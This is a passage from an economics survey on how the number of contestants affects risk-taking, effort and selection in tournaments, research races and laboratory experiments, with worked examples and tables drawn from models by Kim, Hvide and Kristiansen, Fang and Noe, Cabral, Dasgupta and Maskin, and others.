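For example, if effort x costs x², each contestant chooses an effort of 1/√(2n). The table compares this with a contest where nobody can gamble and output equals effort.

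| Contestants (n) | Effort with gambling | Average effort without gambling | Standard deviation of output with gambling | Average best output with gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 3.55 |

The standard deviation of each contestant's gamble levels off at 0.5 as the field grows, whereas with a fixed stake it kept growing. In a larger field each contestant has a smaller chance of the prize, so she works less and has less output to gamble with. Relative to her effort, though, the standard deviation still rises, from 0.58 times her effort in a field of two to seven times in a field of a hundred.

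With these costs, the ability to gamble lowers effort in fields of up to five contestants and raises it in fields of six or more. Kim and colleagues prove that if costs are convex, gambling raises effort in every sufficiently large field. Contestants who can't gamble have to vary their effort to stay unpredictable to rivals. This is wasteful because working harder on some occasions adds more to their costs than working less on others saves. Contestants who can gamble work steadily, since the gamble makes their output unpredictable.

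Without the floor, equilibrium effort would be zero however many contestants there were, as in Hvide's model. A higher floor increases effort. In the field of ten, an organiser who could prevent output from falling below 0.16 would raise effort from 0.22 to 0.32, the most that contestants will supply without losing on average. The standard deviation would fall from 0.46 to 0.33, because contestants would have less output above the floor to gamble with.

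Kim and colleagues find that raising the minimum standard for winning the prize lowers effort. If a firm refuses to promote anyone below a certain output but does nothing to stop output from falling, a contestant who hasn't reached the standard can gamble everything on reaching it.

If contestants can't gamble and costs are convex, giving all the prize money to the winner produces the lowest expected effort of any division, because it makes contestants vary their effort most. The 2025 version by Kim and colleagues shows that this disadvantage disappears when contestants can gamble. The equation x c′(x) = 1/n then holds however the prize money is divided, so winner-take-all produces the same effort as any other division.

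Winner-take-all does strictly better when costs are concave, meaning that each extra unit of effort costs less than the one before. Contestants can then lower the average cost of a given amount of work by varying their effort, so they don't need a separate gamble. A single large prize makes them vary their effort more, and competition leads them to put the saving into additional work. Kim and colleagues extend the result to costs that switch once from convex to concave or the reverse.

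With convex costs, adding a small cost to either gambling or caution would break the tie in effort between winner-take-all and the alternatives. Kim and colleagues expect winner-take-all to produce the least effort if gambling is costly, and more effort than any alternative if caution is costly.

The division of the prize money has a large effect on risk even when it doesn't affect effort. Suppose costs are convex and everyone except the last contestant receives an equal share. The variance of output is then m²/(2n − 1), where m is again each contestant's effort. In a field of ten this is 0.05m², compared with 4.26m² when the winner takes everything. Adding contestants also lowers variance relative to effort under this scheme, whereas it raises it when the winner takes everything. Variance falls from 0.33m² with two contestants to 0.2m² with three and keeps falling as the field grows. A contestant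 needs only to avoid coming last, and a cautious result is more likely to be enough when more people share the prize money.

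## When contestants differ in ability

When ten equally able contestants all gamble, each still wins a tenth of the time. If some contestants are better than others, gambling changes their chances of winning. Organisers who use a contest to select someone, such as an investor choosing a fund manager or a government awarding a production contract to the winner of a research contest, therefore care about selection efficiency, the probability that an able contestant wins.

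A weaker contestant has more to gain from luck. Suppose two contestants' results follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the weaker one's average is 3 points lower. She wins 1.7% of the time, but 28% if she raises her own standard deviation to 5. Hvide and Kristiansen point out that if nothing limits the spread of results, weak contestants in a field of n can secure a 1/n chance of winning whatever the able ones do, so the contest selects no better than a lottery. They therefore built a model in which contestants can take only one particular gamble.

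### One safe method and one gamble

In this model, each contestant is either able or weak, and knows her own type but not her rivals'. The contestant with the highest of four possible results wins the only prize, and a random draw settles ties. The safe method gives an able contestant the second-best result and a weak one the third-best. The gamble gives either type the best result if it succeeds and the worst if it fails, and it succeeds more often for able contestants.

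In Hvide and Kristiansen's main example, each contestant is equally likely to be able or weak, and the gamble succeeds 25% of the time for the able and 20% for the weak. With two contestants, everyone plays safe. A weak contestant who plays safe always loses to an able rival, but she ties with a weak one and wins half of those ties, so her overall chance of winning is 25%. Gambling would reduce it to 20%. An able contestant wins unless both are weak, so selection efficiency is 75%.

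With a third contestant, weak contestants switch to gambling. If everyone played safe, a weak contestant would win only when both rivals were weak and the draw favoured her, which happens one time in twelve (8.3%). Gambling would raise her chance to 20%. Able contestants still play safe, and one of them now wins 66.5% of the time.

Hvide and Kristiansen's working paper gives this last figure as 97/200, or 48.5%. Their formula adds up the cases with one, two and three able contestants, but it counts only two ways of having exactly one able contestant and two ways of having exactly two, when there are three of each. The correct count gives 133/200, or 66.5%, which agrees with the individual chance of winning calculated in the same proof. Their proposition still holds, because 66.5% is less than 75%. Gu's *Mechanism Design for Optimal Contest*, a 2023 Delft master's thesis that works from the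 version published in 2003, contains the same miscount.

Adding a third contestant has two opposing effects on selection efficiency. It raises the chance that at least one contestant is able from 75% to 87.5%, and selection efficiency would also rise to 87.5% if everyone kept playing safe. But weak contestants start to gamble, which lowers selection efficiency by 21 points, more than the 12.5 points the extra contestant would have added. The chance that at least one contestant gambles rises from zero to 87.5%. At most 12.5 points of that rise come from having one more person in the field, because the chance would already have been 75% with two contestants if the weak ones had gambled.

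The same calculations work for larger fields.

| Contestants (n) | Who gambles | Chance that someone able is present | Chance that an able contestant wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nobody | 75% | 75.0% |
| 3 | The weak | 88% | 66.5% |
| 4 | The weak | 94% | 63.1% |
| 5 | The weak | 97% | 58.0% |
| 6 | The weak, and the able a quarter of the time | 98% | 55.4% |
| 8 | The weak, and the able four-fifths of the time | over 99% | 55.1% |
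| 11 | Everyone | over 99% | 55.1% |
| Very large | Everyone | 100% | 55.6% |

Selection efficiency keeps falling as the field grows from three to five contestants, even though nobody's behaviour changes. An able contestant who plays safe loses whenever any weak rival's gamble succeeds, and a larger field contains more weak rivals. Each contestant has a 10% chance of being weak and gambling successfully, so the chance that none of n contestants does this is 0.9ⁿ. Subtracting the 0.4ⁿ chance that all the contestants are weak and all fail gives the figures in the table.

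With six contestants, it is no longer an equilibrium for all the able ones to play safe. If they did, each would win 17.6% of the time, and one who switched to the gamble would win 19.7%. It isn't an equilibrium for them all to gamble either, because one who switched to playing safe would win more often. With six to ten contestants, there is no equilibrium in which everyone of the same type makes the same definite choice, and some contestants have to randomise. With eleven or more, there is an equilibrium in which everyone gambles.

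A better pool of contestants can have the same drawback as a larger one. Suppose there are only two contestants, but each now has a 60% chance of being able. A weak contestant is more likely to meet an able rival, so she gambles. Selection efficiency falls slightly, from 75% to 74.4%. It would have risen to 84% if she had kept playing safe. Hvide and Kristiansen conclude that a firm might do better to exclude some people who are likely to be highly skilled.

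Hvide and Kristiansen also checked whether these results depend on having only four possible outcomes. In simulations with bell curves and three levels of ability, the best contestants played safe and the worst gambled, even when only two contestants competed. Those of middling ability played safe against one rival if the best were rare, but adding a third contestant could lead them to gamble. Over part of the range they tried, this lowered the chance that one of the best would win.

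### Why everyone gambles in a large field

The last row of the table is based on a result in evolutionary theory. Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, asked whether competition for mates could have made males inclined to take risks. In their main model, each individual inherits its choice of lottery from its parent. An infinite population is randomly divided into groups of equal size, and only the individual with the highest outcome in each group reproduces. A lottery spreads if the individuals who choose it win more than their share of contests in every mixed group.

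The riskier lottery need not spread in small groups. Dekel and Scotchmer compare three lotteries that all average 1. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1.5 with probability 2/3 and otherwise nothing. The third pays 2.5 with probability 1/3 and otherwise 0.25. In groups of two, the second usually beats the first, the first usually beats the third, and the third beats the second with probability 5/9, so no ranking by risk can fit the results.

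In large groups, the lottery with the better upper tail has the advantage. One lottery tail dominates another if it is more likely to exceed some level and at least as likely to exceed every higher level. The third lottery tail dominates the other two because only it can pay 2.5. An individual with this lottery in a group with nine who have the second wins about a third of the time, far more than an equal share of a tenth. Dekel and Scotchmer prove that a lottery that tail dominates all the alternatives spreads through the population if groups are large enough, even if its average is lower. A mean-preserving spread always tail dominates the original lottery, so the usual intuition about risk holds for these comparisons in large groups.

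Hvide and Kristiansen's gamble has the better upper tail because only it can reach the best result. In a field of twenty, a contestant who plays safe while the others gamble wins only if all nineteen rivals fail, which happens 0.8% of the time. Even a weak contestant wins more than 4% of the time by gambling. In a very large field, at least one gamble is almost certain to succeed, and the organiser in effect picks at random among those who succeeded. In the example, the able make up 5/9 of that group, because they succeed 25% of the time and the weak 20%. The winner is therefore only slightly more likely to be able than a contestant picked at random from the whole field, half of whom are able.

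This limit is so low because able contestants succeed at the gamble only slightly more often than weak ones. Suppose instead that the gamble succeeds 80% of the time for able contestants and still 20% for weak ones. With two contestants, able ones gamble and weak ones play safe, and selection efficiency is 65%. In a very large field everyone gambles, but able contestants have four-fifths of the successes, so selection efficiency rises to 80%.

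Dekel and Scotchmer found that their result weakens when the whole population competes in a single contest. If one lottery pays 1 or 2 with equal probability and another pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, the first lottery tail-dominates the second. But in a huge contest the winner nearly always has a 2, and both lotteries are equally likely to provide it. To take over in this setting, a lottery needs some chance of a result that the other can never reach. Hvide and Kristiansen's gamble meets this stricter condition, but many real gambles may not.

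### Contestants who learn by trial and error

Real contestants may not work out an equilibrium before they choose. In a thesis, Gu analysed the same model and also simulated contestants who adjust as they go. Gu reports that selection efficiency does not consistently rise or fall with either the quality of the pool or the number of contestants. The pattern is clearer for quality. With two contestants, selection efficiency rises as able contestants become more common, drops where contestants switch to riskier strategies, and then rises again.

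Gu uses algebra to analyze the increase from two contestants to three, and a simulation to extend the analysis to four. The simulation randomly sorted a hundred contestants into groups of four. Winners kept their method for the next round, and losers switched. When a fifth of the contestants had high ability, Gu estimated selection efficiency at about 0.25 in groups of four, compared with 0.43 in pairs.

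This comparison is weak evidence about risk-taking. The contestants in groups of four never settled into an equilibrium, and with three losers for every winner, most of them changed method after each round whether or not the method was a good one. The thesis also describes its measure as the number of able winners divided by the number of able contestants, which would fall in larger groups simply because there are fewer winners. (The code printed for one of the two-person simulations divides by the number of winners instead, which avoids this problem.)

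Gu also compared two rounds of contests between pairs with a single round in groups of four, each of which reduced a hundred contestants to about twenty-five. Losers had no chance to change their method. The pairs did better when half the contestants were able (65% against 58%), but the groups of four did slightly better when only a fifth were (23% against 20%). So the best contest size may depend on how common ability is, even when contestants don't respond to the number of rivals.

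### Contestants who can choose any fair gamble

Hvide and Kristiansen's contestants have only one gamble available, and the amount of damage depends on which one it is. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, removed this restriction. Their contestants choose among the same lotteries as in the fair-gamble equilibrium, except that able contestants' lotteries have a higher average than weak contestants' lotteries. The organiser fills a fixed number of places with the highest performers, and contestants again know only their own ability.

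When contestants are equally able, the chance of winning must rise in a straight line with performance over the range of results they use. An earlier version, *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2018), explains why, when abilities differ, the line may consist of several straight pieces, each flatter than the one before. With two levels of ability, the line has two pieces if competition is mild. Weak contestants use the lower piece and able ones the upper, so able contestants always finish ahead. If competition is severe, weak contestants also try for results in the upper range, and the two pieces merge into one line that starts at zero. A contestant's chance of winning is then proportional to her average performance.

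Let θ be the probability that a contestant is able, and let S and W be the average performance of an able and a weak contestant. With a single place, selection efficiency is whichever of these is smaller:

1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ  or  θS / (θS + (1 − θ)W).

The first expression, which applies when competition is mild, is the chance that at least one contestant is able, and it rises with n. The second applies when competition is severe and does not depend on n. Suppose half the contestants are able and S is four times W. With two contestants, an able one wins 75% of the time. With three or more, an able contestant wins four times as often as a weak one, so selection efficiency is 80% however many people enter. If S is only twice W, two contestants are enough to reach the limit of 67%.

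Beyond some point, therefore, a larger field stops improving selection, but in this model it doesn't make selection worse. Fang and Noe attribute the decline in selection in Hvide and Kristiansen's example to the particular strategies available to those contestants. Risk-taking, however, continues to increase with the size of the field. Once competition is severe, doubling the number of contestants doubles the highest result that anyone aims for.

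Adding contestants does make selection worse if the new ones are less likely to be able. Suppose a firm choosing a new chief executive has three internal candidates, each with an even chance of being able, and S is again four times W. The firm adds three outsiders, which lowers any given candidate's chance of being able from one-half to three-eighths. Selection efficiency falls from 80% to 71%, even though one of the outsiders may well be better than all the insiders. Fang and Noe use this kind of case to explain why a firm that cares only about merit might hold an in-house competition.

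### Fewer places

Competition also becomes more severe when the organiser offers fewer places to the same number of contestants. If nobody gambled, the organiser could then be choosier. The table shows what happens with ten contestants when half the pool is able, an able contestant averages 4 and a weak one averages 1.

| Places | Able share of those selected, without gambling | Able share of those selected, with gambling | Highest result anyone aims for |
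|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 80% | 25 |
| 2 | 99.4% | 80% | 12.5 |
| 5 | 88% | 80% | 5 |
| 6 | 79% | 79% | 4.2 |

Cutting the number of places from five to one almost guarantees that the person selected is able if contestants don't gamble, but has no effect on quality if they do. Contestants who gamble respond by aiming five times as high, and the extra luck cancels the organiser's gain from being more selective.

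An organiser with only one place can reduce risk-taking by approving the top five contestants and choosing among them by lottery. This doesn't lower the chance of choosing an able contestant, which is still 80%. Contestants now compete to finish in the top five, so nobody aims higher than 5. Fang and Noe note that this matches an existing proposal for elite universities to approve more applicants than they can admit and draw lots among them.

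An organiser that can choose the number of places has a reason to offer more when contestants gamble. Suppose it gains 1 for every able person it selects and loses 1 for every weak one. Without gambling, five places are best and give an expected net gain of 3.8. With gambling, five places give 3.0 and six give 3.5. The person who finishes sixth is able only 38% of the time, so the organiser expects to lose on that selection. It still offers the sixth place because doing so makes competition mild enough for the able to finish ahead of the weak. Fang and Noe (2022), in the published version, call this a "Peter principle" policy, after the idea that organisations promote people beyond their competence.

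The contest can also fail to identify anyone worth selecting. If only a tenth of the pool is able, and S is again four times W, at most 31% of those selected will be able. An organiser with the same gains and losses then does best to select nobody, even from a field of a hundred that almost certainly includes someone able.

All this assumes that contestants can gamble without penalty and can choose almost any distribution of results. Fang and Noe report that their main conclusions still hold if contestants must work to acquire their ability, or if scores have an upper limit. But selection is limited because weak contestants can reach the able contestants' range of scores by accepting a high chance of ending near zero. If no gamble could give a weak contestant a first-rate result, as may be true in a long examination with many independent questions, the organiser can learn more from a large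 field.

### The case for more entrants

Fang and Noe cite a 2010 paper by Ryvkin which shows that, when the amount of luck is fixed and contestants cannot change it, adding contestants from the same pool always raises the winner's expected ability. Some of the added contestants will have high ability, and nobody can respond to the larger field by taking more risk.

Even when contestants can gamble, the benefit of extra entrants can be large if ability is rare. Suppose contestants face Hvide and Kristiansen's gamble again, but only a tenth of the pool is able. With three contestants, a weak one who plays safe wins 27% of the time, because her rivals are probably weak too. Gambling would lower her chance to 20%, so everyone can keep playing safe. The third contestant then raises selection efficiency from 19% to 27%. In Fang and Noe's model, if a tenth of the pool is able and S is nine times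 W, selection efficiency rises from 19% with two contestants to 50% with seven before leveling off.

An organiser deciding how many people to admit needs to know how common able contestants are and how much more often their gambles succeed than those of weak contestants. A small field is most attractive when many contestants are able and weak contestants' gambles succeed nearly as often as able ones'. The second condition may be hard to judge in advance, because contestants take these gambles only when competition becomes severe.

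## Research races: being behind and choosing a different path

In most of the models so far, contestants choose without knowing how their rivals are doing. In research, firms can often see who is ahead and adjust, because their rivals publish results, file patents and sell products. In an earlier example, the long shot was the best choice for a contestant who was behind, but that contest was nearly over. In a longer race, a gamble also affects the contestant's position in every later round.

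### Why the contestant behind gambles

Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, models an endless race in which players repeatedly choose between a safe (low-variance) and a risky (high-variance) way of moving forward. He gives conditions under which the leader chooses the safe way and the player who is behind chooses the risky one. Cabral presents this as a formal version of the intuition from sports that a player who is behind has nothing to lose.

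The laggard usually has something to lose, but less than it could gain. Suppose two laboratories sell competing products. In each period the one with the better product earns 1 and the other earns nothing, or each earns 0.5 if they are level. Their relative position then shifts by one step in either laboratory's favour, with a probability of one quarter for each direction, or stays the same. Profit next period is worth eight-ninths as much as profit now. The table gives the value of each position, which is the profit a laboratory can expect from then on, discounted at this rate.

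| Position | 3 behind | 2 behind | 1 behind | Level | 1 ahead | 2 ahead | 3 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.06 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.94 |

A laboratory that is two steps behind gains 0.125 by moving up a step and loses half as much by falling back one. It should prefer a one-off gamble between those two outcomes to staying where it is if the chance of success is more than a third. A laboratory two steps ahead should accept the same gamble only if the chance is more than two-thirds.

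*Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) explains attitudes to risk in a similar race. A leader who already earns the maximum profit cannot do better and may well do worse later. Its value therefore rises more and more slowly as its lead grows, which makes it averse to risk. The laggard's prospects can only improve, so its value rises faster and faster as it catches up, which makes it favor risk.

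This reasoning can fail when a leader is still short of the maximum lead and cares mostly about the next period. Suppose a laboratory earns 0.5 when level, 0.6 when one step ahead and 1 when two steps ahead, and its rival earns the rest. An impatient leader that is one step ahead gains 0.4 from another step and loses only 0.1 if its rival catches up, so it gambles. Its rival could gain 0.1 or lose 0.4, so it plays safe. More patient players care about later periods, when either might be ahead, so the leader has more reason to protect its current advantage. In Cabral's earlier model, if the player ahead always earns more than half the total, a sufficiently patient leader prefers less variance however small its lead.

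Cabral and Anderson (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, reach a similar conclusion for two players who can affect how much the gap between them varies but not its average movement. Patient players take risks when they are far enough behind and play safe when they are far enough ahead. Under a further condition, both take risks when neither is too far ahead, and one player then quickly becomes dominant.

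Both laboratories may want to gamble when they are level. Suppose two laboratories with equally good products compete away almost all their profits, while one with a better product can charge a high price. Each then gains a lot by moving ahead and loses almost nothing by falling behind. This cannot happen in the table, because total profit is the same at every gap and anything one laboratory gains, the other loses.

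*Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* also has two firms. In its equilibrium, the leader invests more and the follower is more likely to take the riskier path. All these models show how a firm's position affects the risks it takes, but they keep the number of firms fixed, so they give no direct evidence about adding rivals.

### From more entrants to more gambling

Adding firms to a research race might seem to increase gambling, because more firms would be behind and firms that are behind gamble.

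The first premise is nearly true by definition, but the distances between contestants change too. Suppose the contestants' positions partway through a race are independent draws from the same bell curve. The table gives the leader's average distance from the middle of the curve and from the runner-up, in standard deviations.

| Contestants (n) | Contestants behind | Leader's distance above the average | Leader's distance above second place |
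|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 9 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 99 | 2.51 | 0.36 |

In a larger field, the typical contestant is further from the front, but the leader is easier to catch. Entrants may also start from different positions than existing contestants. Those who start late tend to be further behind, but one with a newer technology may start ahead of the old leader.

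The second premise comes from races between two firms. Suppose one researcher has published a result worth 30 and the others can beat it only with the long shot, which succeeds one time in five. Trying it costs 5% of the prize, and the leader keeps her published result if she tries it and fails. Against one rival who tries it, she wins 80% of the time if she does nothing and 82% if she tries it too, so the gain isn't worth the cost. Against nine such rivals, her chances are 13% and 20%, so the gain is worth the cost. The leader therefore gambles too in a field of ten, and counting only the laggards would understate how much gambling there is.

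The conclusion fails in the opposite direction when laggards give up. If all 99 laggards in a field of a hundred tried the long shot, each would win about 1% of the time, too rarely to cover the cost of trying. In equilibrium, nineteen try it and the other eighty drop out, because a twentieth would win only 4.9% of the time, which is still too rarely. The leader does nothing, because with so many rivals gambling, her own attempt would gain her too little. Going from ten contestants to a hundred therefore raises the number who gamble from ten to nineteen but lowers the share from 100% to 19%.

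Liu (2023), in *Hail Mary Pass*, studies when players give up in a two-player race. Each player pays a running cost to stay in, and can make steady progress or take a risky move. Only the current leader can finish and win the prize, and the finish comes at random. A follower who makes steady progress behind a steady leader never closes the gap, so she should either gamble or leave. In Liu's equilibrium, the follower gambles as long as she stays in, however poor the average return, and leaves once the gap is too large. Liu points out that players in Cabral and Anderson's model cannot leave.

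Liu's equations imply that a follower stays in the race longer when the prize is larger. Suppose the gamble makes the same average progress as steady work, and its standard deviation after a year equals a year's steady progress. Suppose also that the leader finishes at a rate of 0.2 a year and the interest rate is 5%. The follower then leaves when she is about 1.2 years' work behind if the prize is worth ten times the annual cost of staying in, and about 3.3 years' work behind if it is worth fifty times that cost. In a larger field, a follower who catches the leader still has other rivals to beat, which probably has much the same effect as a smaller prize and makes her leave sooner.

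A leader can also gamble to make the follower quit. Liu finds that when the risky move is slightly faster on average than steady work, the leader takes it if the follower is close to quitting, because gaining a little more ground could end the competition. When the risky move is much faster on average, both players take it throughout.

Crowded markets may also have more risk-taking partly because the chance to take risks attracts entrants. James Ostler's dissertation reports support for the predictions that competition increases strategic risk-taking and that risky strategies help entrepreneurs compete, leading more of them to enter.

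### Taking a different path

A laggard can also try to catch up by doing something different from the leader. Cabral's 2000 paper models this with two laboratories that have fixed budgets and choose between two research paths. They succeed or fail together if they take the same path, but their results are independent if they take different ones. Cabral's example is a search for better superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance, where success depends on which ceramic is tested and not on which laboratory tests it.

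The leader wants to choose the same path as the laggard, because the gap cannot change while both are on it. The laggard wants a different one for the same reason. Correlation made no difference against a single equal rival with a fixed prize, but it matters here because one laboratory is already behind.

If the paths are equally promising, each laboratory chooses between them at random, since the other could exploit any pattern. If one is slightly better, the leader takes it more than half the time and the laggard less than half. For example, suppose two laboratories are two steps apart, and each position is worth what it was in the first table. One path succeeds 50% of the time and the other 45%. In a single round, the leader takes the better path 65% of the time and the laggard 35%. The laggard accepts a lower chance of progress to differ from the leader, so on average it falls further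 behind.

The laboratories choose different paths only if the difference in quality between the paths isn't too large. With the same values, both laboratories take the better path if the other path succeeds less than a third of the time.

Cabral calls the assumption of two players "quite important" and compares the race to competitive sailing. When only two boats compete, the leading boat can cover the other by copying its course. With more boats, the best strategy is much more complicated, and Cabral suspects that research races are similar. One difficulty is that a leader cannot copy two pursuers who have gone in different directions.

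Firms that are behind may also choose an unusual path because it costs them less than the standard one. In *Two Ways to the Top* (Andrews 2016), a firm can use a standard technology or a "crazy" one that succeeds less often for the same effort. A single success with either puts a follower in the lead. The standard technology costs a follower more the further behind it is, because the follower has more knowledge to acquire, while the crazy technology's cost stays the same. A follower therefore reduces its effort as the gap grows, but eventually switches to the crazy technology and stops reducing its effort.

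Andrews gives the example of two IBM scientists in Zurich, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller. In the mid-1980s most specialists expected organic compounds to superconduct at the highest temperatures. Bednorz and Müller weren't experts in organic compounds and tried perovskites, a class of oxides, instead. One of these superconducted at 30 kelvin, far above the previous record. Andrews explains their choice by the long time it would have taken them to learn the conventional approach, which would be a reason to try something else even if they had no liking for risk and few rivals.

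In Andrews's simulations, making the crazy technology cheaper leads both firms to work less when the gap between them is small, because a firm loses less by falling far behind and earns less from a long lead. If the cost falls only slightly, firms can spend a smaller share of their time using the crazy technology, because they stay close together for longer and a follower who does switch to it works harder and succeeds sooner.

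### Research that is too similar or too risky

In *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) compare the projects that two rival research units choose with those that would be best for society. In their main model, society benefits only from the better result, and the winner receives that result's full value while the loser gets nothing. They deliberately keep the number of units at two, so they examine whether competition distorts the choice of projects, not whether more competitors make the distortion worse.

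They conclude that rivals choose projects that are too similar. They assume that results become more highly correlated as projects become more alike, that the possible results are symmetric, and that unusual projects cost more. When a firm chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival is more likely to succeed if the firm fails, which benefits society but not the firm. Dasgupta and Maskin prove a similar result for projects that either succeed or fail. Their result allows firms to dislike risk and the winner to receive less than the full value, and it assumes that unusual projects are less likely to succeed rather than more expensive.

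Suppose two researchers are racing to solve a problem. Path A works 50% of the time and path B works 30% of the time, independently of A. Researchers on the same path succeed or fail together, and if both succeed, a coin flip decides the winner. If both take A, each wins 25% of the time, while one who switched to B would win 22.5% of the time. So both stay on A, and the problem is solved 50% of the time, compared with 65% if one of them took B.

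Adding a third researcher changes this. If all three take A, each wins 16.7% of the time, but one who switches to B wins 20% of the time. So one of them takes the less promising path even though nobody is behind, and society gets the variety it wanted. With seven more researchers, the equilibrium has seven on A and three on B, but the chance that the problem gets solved stays at 65%. The extra successes are what the sociologist Robert Merton called "multiples", the same discovery made by several people independently.

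Dasgupta and Maskin note that if differing from a rival had no cost and didn't affect a project's own prospects, private and social interests would both push two risk-neutral firms as far apart as possible. They cite Sudipto Bhattacharya and Dilip Mookherjee (1986) on this point.

Dasgupta and Maskin also find that competition can make research too risky. They assume that the two projects are independent and that a riskier project is a mean-preserving spread of a safer one. They also assume that the probability density of a firm's results, f(x), doesn't fall too quickly as results improve, so that 1 + x f′(x)/f(x) is positive. This last condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, two identical bell curves fail it at the upper end, yet a small increase in one firm's spread is still worth one and a half times as much to that firm as to society.

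In their illustration, each of two firms has a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. One firm can switch to a project with a range of 3 to 6. Switching raises its own expected reward by 0.28 and lowers its rival's by 0.06, so society gains 0.22. If the riskier project cost 0.25 more, the firm would still choose it, but society would lose slightly.

The direction of the bias depends on what the winner receives. If the winner gets a fixed prize of 4.5 instead of the value of the result, the firm gains nothing from the wider range, because it still wins half the time. It has too little incentive to take risks, since it would refuse to pay even a small amount for the wider range, which would benefit society. With a third firm that also stays between 4 and 5, switching to the wider range raises the chance of winning from 33% to 44%. That increase is worth 0.5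 to the firm, while society's gain is still 0.22, so the incentive to take risks is now too strong.

Other models disagree about whether the market favors risky research too much or too little. Klette and de Meza (1986), in *Is the Market Biased Against Risky R&D?*, study a winner-takes-all patent race. They find that when the distribution of invention times is symmetric, firms never take less risk than is socially optimal and may take more. Their abstract seems to limit the excess risk to races with few competitors. Cabral (2019), in *Bias in Market R&D Portfolios*, derives a necessary and sufficient condition for the market to be biased against risky projects, and notes that much of the earlier theory had found the opposite bias. Färnstrand Damsgaard, Hjertstrand and colleagues (2017), in *Why entrepreneurs choose risky R&D projects*, conclude that entrepreneurs choose risky projects, but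 not risky enough ones. In Das and Klein (2020), *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, two firms choose between a traditional and an innovative method. They choose as a cartel would only if both are equally able to exploit a good innovation.

### Start-ups that want a buyer

*And the Winner is* (Henkel, Rønde and Wagner, 2014) does vary the number of firms in its research model. One established firm competes with entrants, and only the established firm can bring an innovation to market, so the entrants hope it will buy them. No firm starts behind, and all of them choose from the same set of projects at the same cost. Projects with a lower chance of success are worth more if they succeed.

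The established firm buys the most valuable successful innovation and pays the difference in value between that innovation and the next best. In the equilibrium that Henkel and colleagues identify, the established firm has the least radical project. It values a reliable success more than an entrant does, because even having the second-best innovation lowers the price it pays for the best one. The entrants all choose different projects, and the most radical project becomes more radical as more of them enter.

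In the model's example, a successful project is worth 1 minus its chance of success. The established firm chooses a project with a 50% chance. The table gives the entrants' boldest project in the same example.

| Entrants | Chance that the boldest project succeeds | Its value if it succeeds | Average value of the best innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.48 |
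| 5 | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 13% | 0.87 | 0.76 |

The boldest of ten entrants chooses a project worth only 0.11 on average, compared with 0.25 for the established firm's. Even so, Henkel and colleagues show that this equilibrium is the best possible for society, because an entrant earns exactly what its success adds over the next best innovation. If ten entrants instead chose projects like the established firm's, the best innovation would be worth only about 0.5 on average, because no success could be worth more than that.

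In this example, when an eleventh firm enters, there is an equilibrium in which the existing firms keep their projects and the newcomer picks a riskier one. Researchers who measured average risk across the industry would find an increase, while those who followed the same firms over time might find none.

The match between private and social value is easily lost. In *Being the best or being the only one (2025)*, a single start-up and an established firm each choose how much to invest and how radical to be. The start-up may try to have the most valuable project, or spend little and hope to have the only successful one. In an earlier version, *High Risk or Low Cost*, Henkel and Rønde describe these strategies as riskier or cheaper than the established firm's. The firms choose a worse mix of projects than a monopolist would, because they are also competing over how to divide the gains.

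In Henkel and colleagues' model, every failed project also has a value of zero. When a start-up fails, society loses only what was spent on research, so bold projects that usually fail can still be good for society. If a failure could harm customers or bystanders, each additional bold project would add a risk of harm that the purchase price doesn't reflect, and the best number of entrants could be much smaller.

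## Laboratory experiments that vary the number of rivals

The models describe people who reason correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. These models are hard to test outside the laboratory because a larger field usually also has closer rivals and more people who are behind. In an experiment, researchers can randomly assign people to a small or large field, start everyone level and give them all the same task. They can also record how much risk each person chose, not just the results.

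Experimenters who vary the number of rivals cannot also hold every payoff constant. They must either keep the prize the same, which lowers each contestant's average winnings as the field grows, or increase the prize with the field, which makes each win worth more.

Many experiments that vary the number of contestants measure effort. *On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments*, for example, tests a theory in which adding contestants raises effort if good luck is common and lowers it if good luck is rare. Two other such experiments measure risk-taking.

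### Two players against eight

In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) had contestants decide only how much risk to take. Each contestant had 100 boxes, one with a red chip and the rest with green chips, and chose how many to collect. Green chips helped win a prize of 1,000 units but had no other value. Anyone who collected the red chip lost all their green ones and paid a penalty of 50 units. Someone who took 40 boxes therefore had a 40% chance of collecting the red chip.

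Taking 60 boxes instead of 40 is a mean-preserving spread, since both choices give 24 green chips on average. Below 50 boxes, however, taking more raises the average as well as the risk.

Spadoni and Potters ran two kinds of contest, each with two players and with eight. Half the treatments used a lottery contest, in which a contestant's chance of winning equals her share of all the green chips. The other half used an all-pay auction, in which the contestant with the most green chips wins. Groups stayed together for 20 rounds, and players never learned what their rivals had chosen. A programming error made the data from four groups of eight unusable, which left data from 178 people.

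The table compares the number of boxes that contestants took with the number they should take in equilibrium. For the all-pay auction, the predicted number is an average, because contestants should vary their choices at random.

| Contest | Players | Groups | Predicted boxes | Observed boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 2 | 22 | 25 | 36.3 |
| Lottery | 8 | 6 | 38 | 34.8 |
| All-pay auction | 2 | 19 | 45 | 37.7 |
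| All-pay auction | 8 | 6 | 61 | 51.0 |

In the all-pay auction, players in groups of eight took 13 more boxes than players in pairs (p < 0.01). In the lottery contest, the larger field made no detectable difference. Spadoni and Potters estimate that the larger field added about 15 more boxes in the all-pay auction than in the lottery, with a standard error of 4. They report that risk rises most when the field is larger and the contest also rewards small differences sharply.

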